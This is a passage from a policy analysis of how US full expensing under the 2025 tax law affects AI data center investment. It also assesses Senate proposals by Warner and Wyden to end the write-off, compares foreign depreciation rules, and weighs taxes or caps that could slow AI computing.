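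If the companies put all of that money into more capital spending, it would account for 6.7 percent of their 2026 capital spending, or 43 days of growth. Adding the $35 billion that Hartley and colleagues' estimate implies for 2026 brings the amount to $85 billion, or 76 days. This sum counts some of the effect twice, because companies in that study had also received extra cash from the tax cut. The $85 billion is a reasonable upper figure for a year in which money is tight.

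Microsoft's accounts suggest that the $50 billion figure is about right. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft's current tax bill fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year, a drop equal to about 7 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026. However, some of that drop came from other parts of the law.

Cash was not obviously tight in 2025, but it became tighter in 2026. Brookings projects that combined capital spending by the four companies above and Oracle will exceed their cash from operations for the first time in 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in. Investors' worry about AI spending contributed to a one-day fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies at the end of October.

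Even so, these companies can borrow. After its second-quarter results, Meta planned to spend $39 billion to $47 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, compared with operating cash flow of about $32 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It had issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt that quarter and bought back no shares, after buying more than $10 billion a year earlier. Meta's portion of the $50 billion would be around $2.4 billion a quarter, which it could have replaced by borrowing about 10 percent more. The cash effect would become important if lenders or shareholders refused to finance further growth, and the October fall in share prices makes this more plausible than when the law passed.

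### Estimates for the whole economy

Several groups have modeled the law's effect on US investment as a whole. The Congressional Research Service multiplies its estimated change in the user cost by 0.6. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy) reports the Tax Policy Center's model results for the combined effect of full expensing of equipment, immediate deduction of research costs and the looser limit on interest deductions. *The OBBBA Improved the Treatment of Investment* (Parks) gives the Tax Foundation's estimate for permanent full expensing alone.

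| Estimate | What it measures | Investment | Capital stock | GDP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Congressional Research Service | The 2025 law compared with early 2025 rules, long run | +1.3% | | |
| Congressional Research Service | The 2025 law compared with rules due in 2027, long run | +1.7% | | |
| Tax Policy Center | Three business provisions, in 2035 | +1.5% | +0.9% | +0.3% |
| Tax Policy Center | The whole law, in 2035 | +1.0% | +0.4% | +0.5% |
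| Tax Foundation | Permanent full expensing, long run | | | +0.6% |

In the Tax Policy Center's model, the whole law raises investment by less than its business provisions alone would, because its other tax cuts increase the federal debt. The government then competes with companies for savings, which raises their financing costs. Companies building data centers also face these higher costs, which the chip calculation above leaves out.

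The Congressional Research Service's estimate of 1.7 percent matches the first figure for chips only by coincidence. It is an average over all business assets, including buildings, and it also counts the extension of tax cuts for unincorporated businesses, which do not affect hyperscalers.

None of these models isolates AI, because they sort investment by type of asset and not by its use. The Congressional Research Service puts servers in the same equipment category as tractors and machine tools. Official statistics have no AI sector either. The models also describe the economy after companies have had many years to adjust to the new rules. They are not designed to explain why a group of companies raised spending by 80 percent in one year.

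Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, come closest to an estimate for AI. They model a bill that would deny full expensing to AI data centers and find that it would reduce long-run GDP by less than 0.05 percent. But they treat AI hardware as a share of all information and communication equipment, and do not report how much data center investment would fall. In their central case, they also assume that only $65 billion of investment would lose the write-off in 2027, less than a tenth of what four companies plan to spend worldwide in 2026.

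### Who gives the law credit

In July 2025 Treasury officials told Fox Business that the law had caused a "capex comeback", citing figures from before it passed. Production of business equipment had grown at an annual rate of 23 percent in the first quarter and 11 percent in the second. If businesses had been investing mainly because they expected the law, growth should have sped up as the bill got closer to passing. The figures also count only equipment made in the United States, and most AI chips are made in Taiwan.

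A better test is whether companies that had the same tax break but less interest in AI also invested more. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measured this interest using transcripts of public companies' earnings calls. For each call, the researchers counted the positive words in sentences that mentioned AI, subtracted the negative ones and divided by the total number of sentences. They labeled a company AI-positive in a quarter if its score was well above the average since 2012.

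Companies with positive AI scores accounted for all the growth in public companies' capital spending from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Investment by the other companies, about three quarters of the total number, fell slightly. In 2025 the largest companies with positive scores contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points of growth, most of it from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many smaller companies that were enthusiastic about AI did not increase investment much, but they rent computing from the large ones.

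This is strong evidence that the tax law did not cause a general investment boom. A boom caused by the write-off should have been strongest among companies that buy long-lived equipment, because the write-off is worth up to three times as much for that equipment as for chips. However, the data cover only one quarter after the law passed, and the other companies might have cut their investment further without the law. The study also cannot show that optimism caused the spending, since a company that has decided to build data centers has good reason to speak well of AI.

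Companies' statements to investors also point to demand. Later in July 2025, Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year from $75 billion to $85 billion. It attributed the increase to more servers, the timing of deliveries and faster construction, mainly to meet demand from cloud customers (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2025). Alphabet said on its *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had signed as many cloud deals worth over $1 billion in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. By the spring of 2026, its backlog of cloud contracts had reached $460 billion.

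On Meta's first earnings call after the law passed, Mark Zuckerberg said that strong business performance "enables us to invest heavily in our AI efforts" (Meta, 2025). In its third-quarter results, the company said it expected the law to reduce its federal tax payments significantly (Meta, 2025). Its finance chief, Susan Li, attributed its spending to its AI priorities, Computer Weekly reports.

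These statements are weak evidence that the law had no effect, because executives have a reason to emphasize customers over tax breaks, and a finance department can factor in the tax saving without anyone mentioning it on a call. But if the saving had been a main reason for spending tens of billions of dollars more, executives would probably have told shareholders who were worried about the cost.

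Matt Gardner of ITEP argues that companies are racing to build because they expect AI to be very profitable. He told Faler that the idea that they are building because of the tax law "doesn't pass the laugh test". The companies' plans support his view for most of the spending, which was already growing by more than 60 percent a year before the law. His claim goes too far if it means that the law had no effect, because a company with excellent reasons to build can still order slightly more when chips cost it 2 percent less.

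### Whether the tax saving is a windfall

If companies would have made at least 90 percent of the investment anyway, most of the tax saving goes to investment that the law didn't cause, which critics call a windfall. In *The “Windfall” Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, Michel rejects that term for new investment. Michel argues that a company's costs come before its income, so under a well-designed tax its payments should fall during a building boom and rise afterward.

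Michel does accept the word for one part of the law, which lets companies deduct their remaining research costs from before 2025 sooner. "You can't change behavior in the past," Michel writes, estimating that this part accounts for about 6 percent of the ten-year cost of the law's expensing provisions. Michel is less concerned that full expensing was backdated, because the president had previewed it in a spring address to Congress. However, the four companies had announced plans to spend over $320 billion before that speech.

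Michel and Gardner are partly answering different questions. Michel defends immediate deduction as the correct way to tax a business, which it could be even if it changed nobody's behavior. Gardner asks whether the public got more investment for its money. Michel does cite evidence on that question, including a study in which bonus depreciation raised investment by 15.8 percent at the manufacturing plants that gained most, compared with other plants. That result may not apply to AI chips, because factory machinery often has longer tax schedules and few manufacturers were responding to a comparable boom.

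Investment per dollar of lost revenue is a fairer measure of what the public gets. Compared with the old law's 20 percent bonus, full expensing in 2026 costs the government about 1.9 cents in present value for each dollar companies spend on chips. Under the lower two estimates of how companies respond, each dollar of lost revenue brings 75 cents to $2.60 of additional investment if suppliers can deliver the extra chips, and less in a shortage. Full expensing can therefore add a useful amount of investment even though most of the money goes to companies that would have invested anyway.

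Estimates of the total cost also depend on which rules full expensing is compared with. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that permanent full expensing costs about $363 billion over ten years compared with the old law. *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense* (Batchelder 2026) gives about $2 trillion because it uses something closer to economic depreciation as the baseline. Both figures cover all industries, and neither shows how much AI companies would have spent under other rules.

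### Comparisons that would give a better answer

Researchers could isolate the effect by comparing companies that can use the deduction with similar ones that cannot. When the law passed, a profitable data center company's user cost for chips fell by 1.7 percent, while a company with years of losses ahead gained almost nothing. If the profitable companies then increased their orders by more, the tax rule would be a likely reason. But profitable companies can also borrow more cheaply and get chips sooner, and leasing between the two groups would make the effect harder to measure. Comparing companies with similar businesses but different amounts of unused past losses would avoid some of these problems.

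Researchers could also compare states that follow the federal rule with states that do not. If a state with a 6 percent corporate tax does not follow the rule, the user cost of chips there rises by only about 0.7 percent, so the effect would be hard to detect. Many states also tax a share of a company's nationwide profit based on where it makes its sales, so a hyperscaler would get the same state deduction wherever it put the chips. The comparison would work better for smaller operators that do most of their business in one state. Researchers would also have to account for sales tax exemptions on servers, which can be worth several times as much as a state's adoption of the federal rule.

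A more promising test would compare what a company builds inside and outside the United States. Only US equipment gets the write-off, while the company's optimism about AI and its access to money are the same in both places. If full expensing matters, the US share of the company's spending should have risen after the law passed. Researchers could begin with the property values that large companies publish by region. They would need to separate the effect of the tax law from the effects of tariffs on imported servers and of differences in how quickly each country can supply power.

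Detailed tax returns would help with all of these comparisons, but they become available long after the spending. Even with good data, the effect would be hard to measure. The middle estimate in the table implies a difference of about $35 billion in 2026, but the four companies raised their plans for that year by about $110 billion between February and October, while the write-off stayed the same.

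## Proposals to end immediate write-offs for AI data centers

In the summer of 2026, two Democratic senators proposed ending the immediate write-off for data centers but keeping it for other businesses. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill in July. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, published a white paper in August and draft legislation in October. Both plans would return new chips to the ordinary five-year MACRS schedule, but they define the affected data centers differently, and Wyden's would also tax what data centers earn.

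### Warner's bill

U.S. Senator Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny bonus depreciation to "any property used in an AI data center". That includes chillers, generators and ordinary storage servers as well as AI chips.

The bill defines an AI data center as a building or group of buildings dedicated to housing computing and network equipment, including at least one graphics processor (GPU). The facility must provide data storage, processing and transport, and at least 20 percent of it must be used to develop or run AI.

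A building is exempt from the rule if it has a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for environmentally efficient buildings. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency could jointly approve an equivalent standard. Keeping the write-off is worth about $700 million for a one-gigawatt data center, which would give the owner a strong reason to get the certificate. LEED doesn't rate the amount of computing inside a building, so a company could write off any number of chips in certified buildings. The exception covers a building that "has obtained" its certificate, but the text doesn't specify how to treat chips put into use while the application is pending.

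The change would apply to property placed in service after the bill becomes law, even if it was ordered earlier, giving companies a reason to rush to install chips before then. It would also cover new chips in existing data centers.

The rest of the bill would require data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more to report their water use, electricity use, emissions and backup power each year. Knowing violations could bring fines of up to $100,000 a day. Operators would not have to report what share of their computing is AI, so the reports would do little to help the tax authorities apply the 20 percent test.

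### Wyden's white paper and draft bill

Wyden's white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, would end three federal tax benefits for new data centers. The first is bonus depreciation on assets companies buy to build and supply them.

The second benefit is the opportunity zone program, which lets investors who put capital gains into designated low-income areas postpone tax on those gains and avoid tax on later growth. Wyden's staff argue that data centers create few lasting jobs in these areas. SEJ's *Rural Data Centers Are in for a Big Federal Tax Break* (2026) reports that rural projects could qualify from 2027 for large benefits under the 2025 tax law, although some hyperscalers do not seem eager to use them.

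The third is the special treatment of real estate investment trusts, which generally pay no corporate tax on profits they distribute to shareholders. Rent from new data centers would no longer qualify. This would affect a landlord that owns only the building far more than ending bonus depreciation would, because the building never received bonus depreciation.

Wyden would also tax operators of US data centers at a low single-digit percentage of their receipts, with no deduction for costs. A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center has no separate receipts for the computing, so the largest companies would pay tax on either their actual receipts or a calculated minimum, whichever was larger. The minimum would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as electricity and wages, and a typical technology-industry profit margin. As an example,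 the staff suggest applying it to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets.

*Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel 2026) applies a 3 percent receipts tax to a hypothetical $1 billion data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15 percent profit margin. The tax would be $6.6 million a year, or a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 percent of the profit in this example, the owner would keep nothing. With a 10 percent margin, the new tax alone would take 30 percent of the profit.

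Michel is right that a tax on receipts is hardest on the least profitable operators. A neocloud with thin margins could lose a larger share of its profit than Microsoft would, even if the hyperscalers pay most of the tax, as Wyden's staff expect.

A 3 percent receipts tax would reduce the return on such a project by about as much as ending full expensing would. In the Tax Foundation's calculations for a similar project, a loss of about $6.7 million a year would cancel the whole gain from the 2025 tax law.

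Wyden released the promised draft text on October 23. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the draft includes the new tax and removes bonus depreciation and opportunity zone benefits. It also removes research tax credits for data centers, which the white paper did not list.

### What the sponsors want

Neither senator presents these measures as a way to slow AI. Wyden's staff want revenue to help communities and workers cope with higher energy prices, strained local resources and lost jobs. They write that their proposals "will not end data center development" and consider the tax breaks wasteful because demand is strong enough without them.

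Sen. Mark Warner's bill would tie the write-off to environmental efficiency and give communities more information about nearby data centers. A separate bill would put the revenue into a fund for retraining workers, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The efficiency and retraining aims conflict because each data center that meets the efficiency standard keeps its write-off and adds nothing to the fund.

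A real estate industry group objects to calling the write-off a special incentive. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) calls Wyden's changes discriminatory penalties because they exclude data centers from rules that cover other kinds of investment. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, predicts that companies will build data centers without subsidies and says he would start by removing "all the subsidies".

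Some Republicans have also criticized data center tax breaks. Bramwell (2026), in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno proposed a federal tax equal to the full value of any state or local incentive. This tax would not change the federal write-off. In September, Senate Democrats asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much the 2025 law had saved them on AI, according to Almazora (2026), in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

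The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends but that the issue might return in 2027. Unpassed bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Warner would have to reintroduce it. After the November elections, Senate Republicans blocked a vote on another Wyden measure, a ban on data centers on public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

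### Why the revenue turns negative

Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. Allowing for the small loss of GDP, less than 0.05 percent in the long run, lowers this to $18.2 billion. Their range depends on how many data centers get the environmental certificate and how many pass the 20 percent AI threshold:

| Estimate | Share with a LEED certificate | Share above the AI threshold | Investment losing the write-off in 2027 | Revenue, 2027–2036 |
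|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 25% | 35% | $37.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Central | 10% | 50% | $65.0 billion | $29.9 billion |
| High | 0% | 70% | $101.1 billion | $46.6 billion |

In the central estimate, the bill raises $6.9 billion in 2027 and more than $6 billion a year through 2030. The yearly figure then falls to $0.6 billion in 2033, −$0.3 billion in 2034 and −$1.1 billion in 2036.

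The revenue turns negative because ending the write-off mostly brings tax payments forward. For a single $100 purchase of chips, the change in tax is:

| Year | Change in tax from ending the write-off |
|---|---:|
| 1 | +$16.80 |
| 2 | −$6.72 |
| 3 | −$4.03 |
| 4 | −$2.42 |
| 5 | −$2.42 |
| 6 | −$1.21 |
| Total | $0 |

While spending on chips is growing, the extra tax on this year's purchases exceeds the lower tax on earlier ones. Lautz and colleagues assume that the affected investment grows by 20.5 percent a year through 2030 and then gradually declines. By 2034, companies are deducting so much for chips from the boom years that the government collects less than it would under full expensing.

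The lasting gain to the government is the interest it saves by collecting tax sooner. If it borrows at 4 percent, it saves about 1.4 cents per dollar of chips. That is about $0.9 billion on the $65 billion of affected investment in 2027, compared with the $6.9 billion the estimate shows for that year. If a retraining fund spent the whole $6.9 billion, most of that would be money the Treasury would soon give up through later deductions. Wyden's receipts tax would instead raise money for as long as data centers had customers.

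The estimate probably understates how much investment the bill would affect. Dividing each scenario's 2027 investment by its assumed percentages gives the same starting pool of about $144 billion of data center equipment. The four largest companies alone may buy about $444 billion of eligible US equipment in 2026, three times as much. Using that figure and leaving the other assumptions unchanged would raise the central revenue estimate to around $90 billion. On the other hand, the central estimate assumes that only 10 percent of data centers get a certificate, which looks low when a certificate could save the owner of a large site hundreds of millions of dollars.

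### Hard cases

King & Spalding and Lautz and colleagues point out that Warner's bill has no method for measuring whether 20 percent of a data center serves AI. Suppose a building has 100 racks of AI servers that draw 100 kilowatts each and 900 racks of ordinary servers that draw 10 kilowatts each. AI takes up 10 percent of the racks but uses 53 percent of the power. The owner would lose the write-off on everything in the building if AI's share were measured by power, but would keep all of it if the share were measured by racks.

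A company could also change the result by choosing which buildings to count together. If one of five equal buildings on a campus runs only AI, the campus is exactly 20 percent AI and all five lose the write-off. If the company adds a sixth building of ordinary servers, the share falls to 16.7 percent and all six keep the write-off. If it treats every building separately, only the AI building loses it.

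Mixed use would cause disputes even with an agreed measure. The bill borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 law that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That includes software that ranks search results, chooses advertisements or detects card fraud, which often runs on the same servers as other work, so many data centers built before the chatbot boom might pass the 20 percent mark.

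The definition of a GPU may be too narrow. It describes a circuit designed for image rendering, graphics and parallel computation. Google's tensor processing units do parallel computation for AI but don't render images, so a data center that used them instead of GPUs might not legally count as an AI data center.

A company that rents out computing can see which chips a customer rents and how heavily it uses them, but often not what it uses them for. A film studio might use rented GPUs to render animated scenes one month and to train a video model the next. The cloud company could ask customers to certify their use, but it claims the write-off for the year the chips enter service, and its customers may change later. A rule could instead presume that certain chips are used for AI unless the owner proves otherwise. This would be easier to enforce, but it would put the burden of proof on weather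 forecasters and engineers who use the same chips.

Warner's bill covers any property used in an AI data center, whoever owns it. A bank that rents space for two racks of ordinary servers in a shared data center could lose its write-off because other tenants use their servers for AI.

The same wording prevents a simple workaround through leasing. An investor who buys chips and leases them to an AI company still loses the write-off if the chips go into an AI data center. For a leased data center, the bill also refers to an older Treasury regulation that generally sets depreciation as if the user owned the property. A contract for cloud services may not be a lease, though, so this rule would not resolve cases where the owner doesn't know how the customer uses the equipment.

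Moving chips after the first year could be an easier way to avoid the rule. Under Treasury's current regulations, a company generally keeps its bonus depreciation if the property stops qualifying in a later year. A company could start new chips in a certified building, or one below the 20 percent threshold, and later move them to an AI data center. This would save about $23,100 per $1 million of chips compared with MACRS. A week out of service would cost about $5,600, so a quick move between nearby buildings could be worthwhile. Congress could prevent this by reclaiming the tax benefit when chips move, but the tax authorities would have to track individual servers for years.

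Wyden's white paper avoids the AI-use test by covering facilities that mainly hold equipment to process, store or send digital information, whatever the purpose. The drawback is that this definition also covers ordinary web hosting and video streaming. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate computing departments and small local operators from the receipts tax, but Lautz and colleagues object that these categories need definitions.

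The proposal applies only to new data centers. If chips installed in old buildings keep the write-off, companies have a reason to fill those buildings with AI chips and replace the chips there every few years. Wyden's staff would have to decide when a refitted building counts as new.

Wyden's receipts tax uses a more practical test for the largest customers. The calculated minimum would apply when a customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services and takes more than half of a site's output. An auditor can check both conditions from contracts and payments without knowing what the customer's programs do.

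### Write-off rules in other countries

Lautz and colleagues warn that both proposals could push data centers overseas, and Lincicome has a similar worry about blocking their construction. Whether a tax change would do this depends partly on how other countries tax the same equipment.

Britain taxes company profits at 25 percent and lets companies deduct the full cost of new computing equipment in the first year, with no end date. For equipment they buy to lease out, the first-year deduction is 40 percent. Canada's 2024 budget proposed a full first-year deduction for computers that enter service before 2027. Canada's ordinary schedule is also fast, letting companies deduct 55 percent of the remaining cost each year.

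Germany lets companies deduct up to 30 percent of the remaining cost of equipment each year if they buy it between July 2025 and the end of 2027. A separate rule lets them write off office computers and small servers within a year, but it doesn't cover large data center servers. Japan generally uses a five-year life for servers and lets companies deduct 40 percent of the remaining cost each year. Its 2026 tax reform plan added an immediate write-off for large projects with an expected return of at least 15 percent. In the United Arab Emirates, tax deductions generally follow a company's published accounts, and large multinationals pay at least 15 percent in tax.

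The next table applies these rules to $1 million of chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year, with a 7 percent required return. The calculations use a seven-year life in Germany and a six-year book life in the Emirates. Where deductions are spread over several years, the first year counts as half a year.

| Country and rule | Approximate tax rate | Yearly user cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States, full expensing | 21% | $370,000 |
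| United States, MACRS (either senator's proposal) | 21% | $380,800 |
| Britain, full expensing | 25% | $370,000 |
| Canada, full first-year deduction | 26% | $370,000 |
| Japan, immediate write-off | 31% | $370,000 |
| Japan, ordinary schedule | 31% | $388,300 |
| United Arab Emirates | 15% | $381,600 |
| Germany, 30 percent schedule | 30% | $393,600 |

The United States now matches the most generous countries. Under the proposals, it would be close to the United Arab Emirates and still more generous than Germany or Japan's ordinary schedule. The user cost measures only what chips must earn to break even, but for the owner of a very profitable data center, the tax rate on the rest of its income also matters. If chips in the United States were on MACRS, tax would be lower in Britain until the chips earned about $583,000 a year. Above that, Britain's higher tax rate would outweigh its faster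 write-off.

### How the United States taxes equipment abroad

A US company can't avoid US tax rules just by putting its chips in another country. If it owns them directly, it must deduct their cost in even amounts over time, under the slower depreciation system for foreign equipment. The user cost is then about $384,900 a year before any foreign tax. That is $14,900 more than for chips in the United States under full expensing, and $4,100 more than it would be for them under MACRS.

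Large companies usually own foreign data centers through local subsidiaries, which pay local tax first. The United States then taxes the subsidiaries' profits at about 12.6 percent and gives a credit for 90 percent of the foreign tax.

These two systems can cancel part of a foreign write-off. Suppose a British subsidiary with other profits buys $1 million of chips. It deducts the full amount from its British income in the first year, but its American parent can count only $100,000 of that deduction when calculating US tax. The remaining $900,000 is still taxable in the United States, where the tax on it could reach $113,400. Britain collected no tax on that income, so the parent gets no credit for British tax, though it may have spare credits from other countries. When British tax comes due later, the company may have more credits than it can use, and it can't carry the excess to another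 year. The British and Canadian rows of the table are therefore too favorable for some American companies.

### Tax compared with power, export controls and speed

Replacing full expensing with MACRS would add about $324 million to the yearly user cost of a data center with one gigawatt of servers and $30 billion of hardware. Running at full power all year, the servers would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a foreign site with a full write-off would lose this whole advantage if its electricity cost 3.7 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

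The premium that British industrial customers pay over US electricity prices is far larger than that, and the German premium usually is too. Canadian provinces with plentiful hydroelectric power are more serious competitors because they can combine cheap electricity with a fast write-off. New US rules on power could matter as much as the tax change. Harder (2026) reports in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* that Congress is considering imposing new costs and restrictions on data centers while speeding up energy infrastructure construction.

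Export controls make it harder for companies to move AI data centers to the Gulf. Since October 2023, US rules have required a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, but generally not to Britain, Canada, Germany or Japan. A company can plan for a slower tax schedule more easily than for a license that the US government may delay or refuse.

How soon a site is ready probably matters more than the write-off or a few cents on the price of power. Leaving finished chips idle for four weeks costs their owner about as much as full expensing saves. If a foreign site could get power a year before an American one, a company with customers waiting might choose it with or without the write-off. If the American site were ready first, losing the write-off would rarely make the company wait for the foreign one.

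The proposals could still move some investment abroad. If a company building several data centers has American and Canadian sites with similar power prices and opening dates, a 2.9 percent difference in the cost of chips could decide where its next order goes. AI models don't have to be trained near their users, so training can move more easily than services that must answer quickly or keep data in the country. But most of the large differences between sites are in power, permits and access to chips. The warning that construction would move abroad is therefore plausible for some projects but weak for American data centers as a whole.

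## Whether depreciation rules could deliberately slow or steer AI computing

Both senators would go no further than MACRS, but Congress could adopt rules for chips that are much harsher than MACRS or more generous than full expensing. A government that wanted to control the pace of AI computing would need to know how much depreciation rules can change costs, and whether another tool would work better.

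### How far the schedule can move the cost of chips

The table applies the user cost formula to $1 million of chips, with the same 7 percent return, 21 percent tax rate and 30 percent yearly loss in value as before. The 15-year schedule has equal yearly deductions, with half a year's worth in the first year. The last column gives the electricity tax that would add as much as the depreciation rule to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center with $30 billion of hardware.

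| Tax treatment of chips | z | Yearly user cost | Rise from full expensing | Same effect as a purchase tax that companies can't deduct | Same effect as an electricity tax per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full expensing | 1.00 | $370,000 | | | |
| MACRS | 0.89 | $380,800 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 3.7 cents |
| Economic depreciation | 0.81 | $388,600 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 6.4 cents |
| Equal deductions over 15 years | 0.63 | $406,500 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 12.5 cents |
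| No deduction ever | 0 | $468,400 | 26.6% | 21.0% | 33.7 cents |

If companies could deduct the purchase tax, as they can deduct sales tax on equipment, its rate would have to match the rise in user cost. A 2.9 percent tax would then have the same effect as MACRS.

Depreciation rules cannot raise the cost of chips by more than the figure in the table's last row, because the government can't withhold more than the 21 cents of tax relief it gives on each dollar deducted. At the 35 percent tax rate that applied before 2018, the limit would have been 54 percent. If the government refused all deductions, tax would take 58 percent of the return on a chip that was barely worth buying, compared with 34 percent under the 15-year schedule.

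A 15-year schedule would have less effect in practice unless Congress also changed the rules for scrapped equipment. A company that scraps its chips in the sixth year can normally deduct the remaining 70 percent of their cost, which reduces the rise in user cost from 9.9 to 6.4 percent. A complete ban on deductions would also have to cover rented chips. Otherwise a company could rent from an owner outside the rule and deduct the rent.

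Even the harshest treatment would have a small effect compared with the growth in spending. Suppose the four largest cloud companies were going to spend 80 percent more on chips next year than this year, and a government wanted to hold their spending flat. The user cost would have to rise by 32 percent at Hartley and colleagues' estimate of how companies respond, or by 166 percent at the Congressional Research Service's midpoint. Zwick and Mahon's estimate for the largest companies implies only 14 percent, but it probably overstates how strongly chip spending responds. Economists estimated all these responses from much smaller changes in cost, so they are rough guides at this scale.

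Growth would also resume from the lower level the following year. The method that gave a delay of 11 to 38 days for MACRS would give a delay in purchases of 35 to 123 days for the 15-year schedule and 88 to 309 days for a permanent loss of all deductions.

Congress could also go beyond full expensing to speed up construction. If it let companies deduct 130 percent of the price, as Britain's super-deduction did, the user cost of chips would fall by 8 percent. During a shortage, suppliers would probably capture much of the benefit by raising prices.

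### Other taxes and limits on the same scale

State sales tax exemptions can be worth more to a data center than full expensing. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent state sales tax, and large projects also avoid local taxes of up to 2 percent, according to the Compute Law Blog. A company that paid the tax could deduct it, so the exemption's net value on $1 million of chips is $49,400, or up to $65,200 for a large project, compared with $23,100 for full expensing.

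Hong (2026) reports in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that nearly three quarters of states offer tax incentives for data centers. The exemptions often continue for years after construction, so they also cover replacement chips. Hong cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. On $1 billion of equipment, it would avoid $82.5 million in sales tax at the full Texas rate.

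Local property taxes can matter as much as depreciation rules. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* lists property tax reductions of up to 80 percent in Virginia and 75 percent in Nevada and Texas. If a county taxed chips at 2 percent of their value each year, a 75 percent reduction would save $15,000 a year on $1 million of chips, while full expensing lowers their yearly user cost by $10,800.

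These state and local tax breaks are a poor way to control the national pace of construction, because if one state ended its exemption, companies could build in another. To slow construction across the country, dozens of legislatures would have to act together, and each would have a reason to keep its exemption while the others ended theirs.

A federal tax on chips could raise their user cost by more than changes to depreciation rules could. A 30 percent tax would raise it by 30 percent, and Congress could set a higher rate. The tax would also affect companies with no taxable profit, which lose little under a slower depreciation schedule.

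Taxes on use would apply to chips that companies have already installed. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Such a tax is fairly easy to collect because utilities already meter electricity, though tax authorities would need another way to measure power that a data center generates itself. The tax would encourage companies to replace older chips with more efficient ones, so computing could keep growing while electricity use did not.

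Taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would be less consistent. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that companies define tokens differently, so the same request could produce different tax bills on different models. A token tax on customers would also miss the computing that developers use to train new models. A tax on rented computing would cover training on rented chips, but companies that own their chips would escape it unless the tax also covered their internal use.

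Direct limits, by contrast, fix the amount of computing and let its cost adjust. If a government capped chip purchases at 10 percent below their expected level, purchases would fall by that much however strongly companies respond to cost. A tax would have to raise the user cost by 5 percent to achieve the same cut at Hartley and colleagues' estimate, or by 19 percent at the Congressional Research Service's. But a cap could become very costly if demand grew faster than the government expected.

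A government could issue tradable permits for computing and let companies bid for them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes such permits in a survey of ways to share the gains from AI. A license could be more selective and apply only to very large training runs, for example, but officials would have to inspect those runs and decide which to allow.

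### Arguments for making computing cheaper or more expensive

Economists who oppose an immediate tax on computing often treat it as an input the whole economy needs. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a tax on computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They advise governments to avoid taxing AI capital in the short term and to rely more on consumption taxes. Korinek serves unpaid on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no role in the analysis.

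*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends different taxes for two stages of AI development. In the first stage, AI replaces much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax then raises revenue from the gains from AI without discouraging companies from investing. In the second stage, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, such as building more data centers. A consumption tax would miss those resources, so taxing AI capital directly becomes the main source of revenue.

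In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate in the second stage equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent a year. A deductible 4 percent tax on the value of $1 million of chips would raise their user cost by 10.8 percent, slightly more than the 15-year schedule would.

Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise revenue and explicitly leave out the use of taxes to reduce existential risk. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to tax chips merely for revenue, but it doesn't address the concern that faster growth in computing is dangerous. They also note that taxing technologies that replace workers can steer companies toward tools that help workers, although this stops working once human labor has lost most of its value.

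Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, use a different model and assume that AI lowers the pay of people who do mental work relative to those who do manual work. They find that a government should subsidize AI capital at first and tax it once mental workers begin to consider manual jobs. This result also concerns pay and incentives to work, not accidents or misuse.

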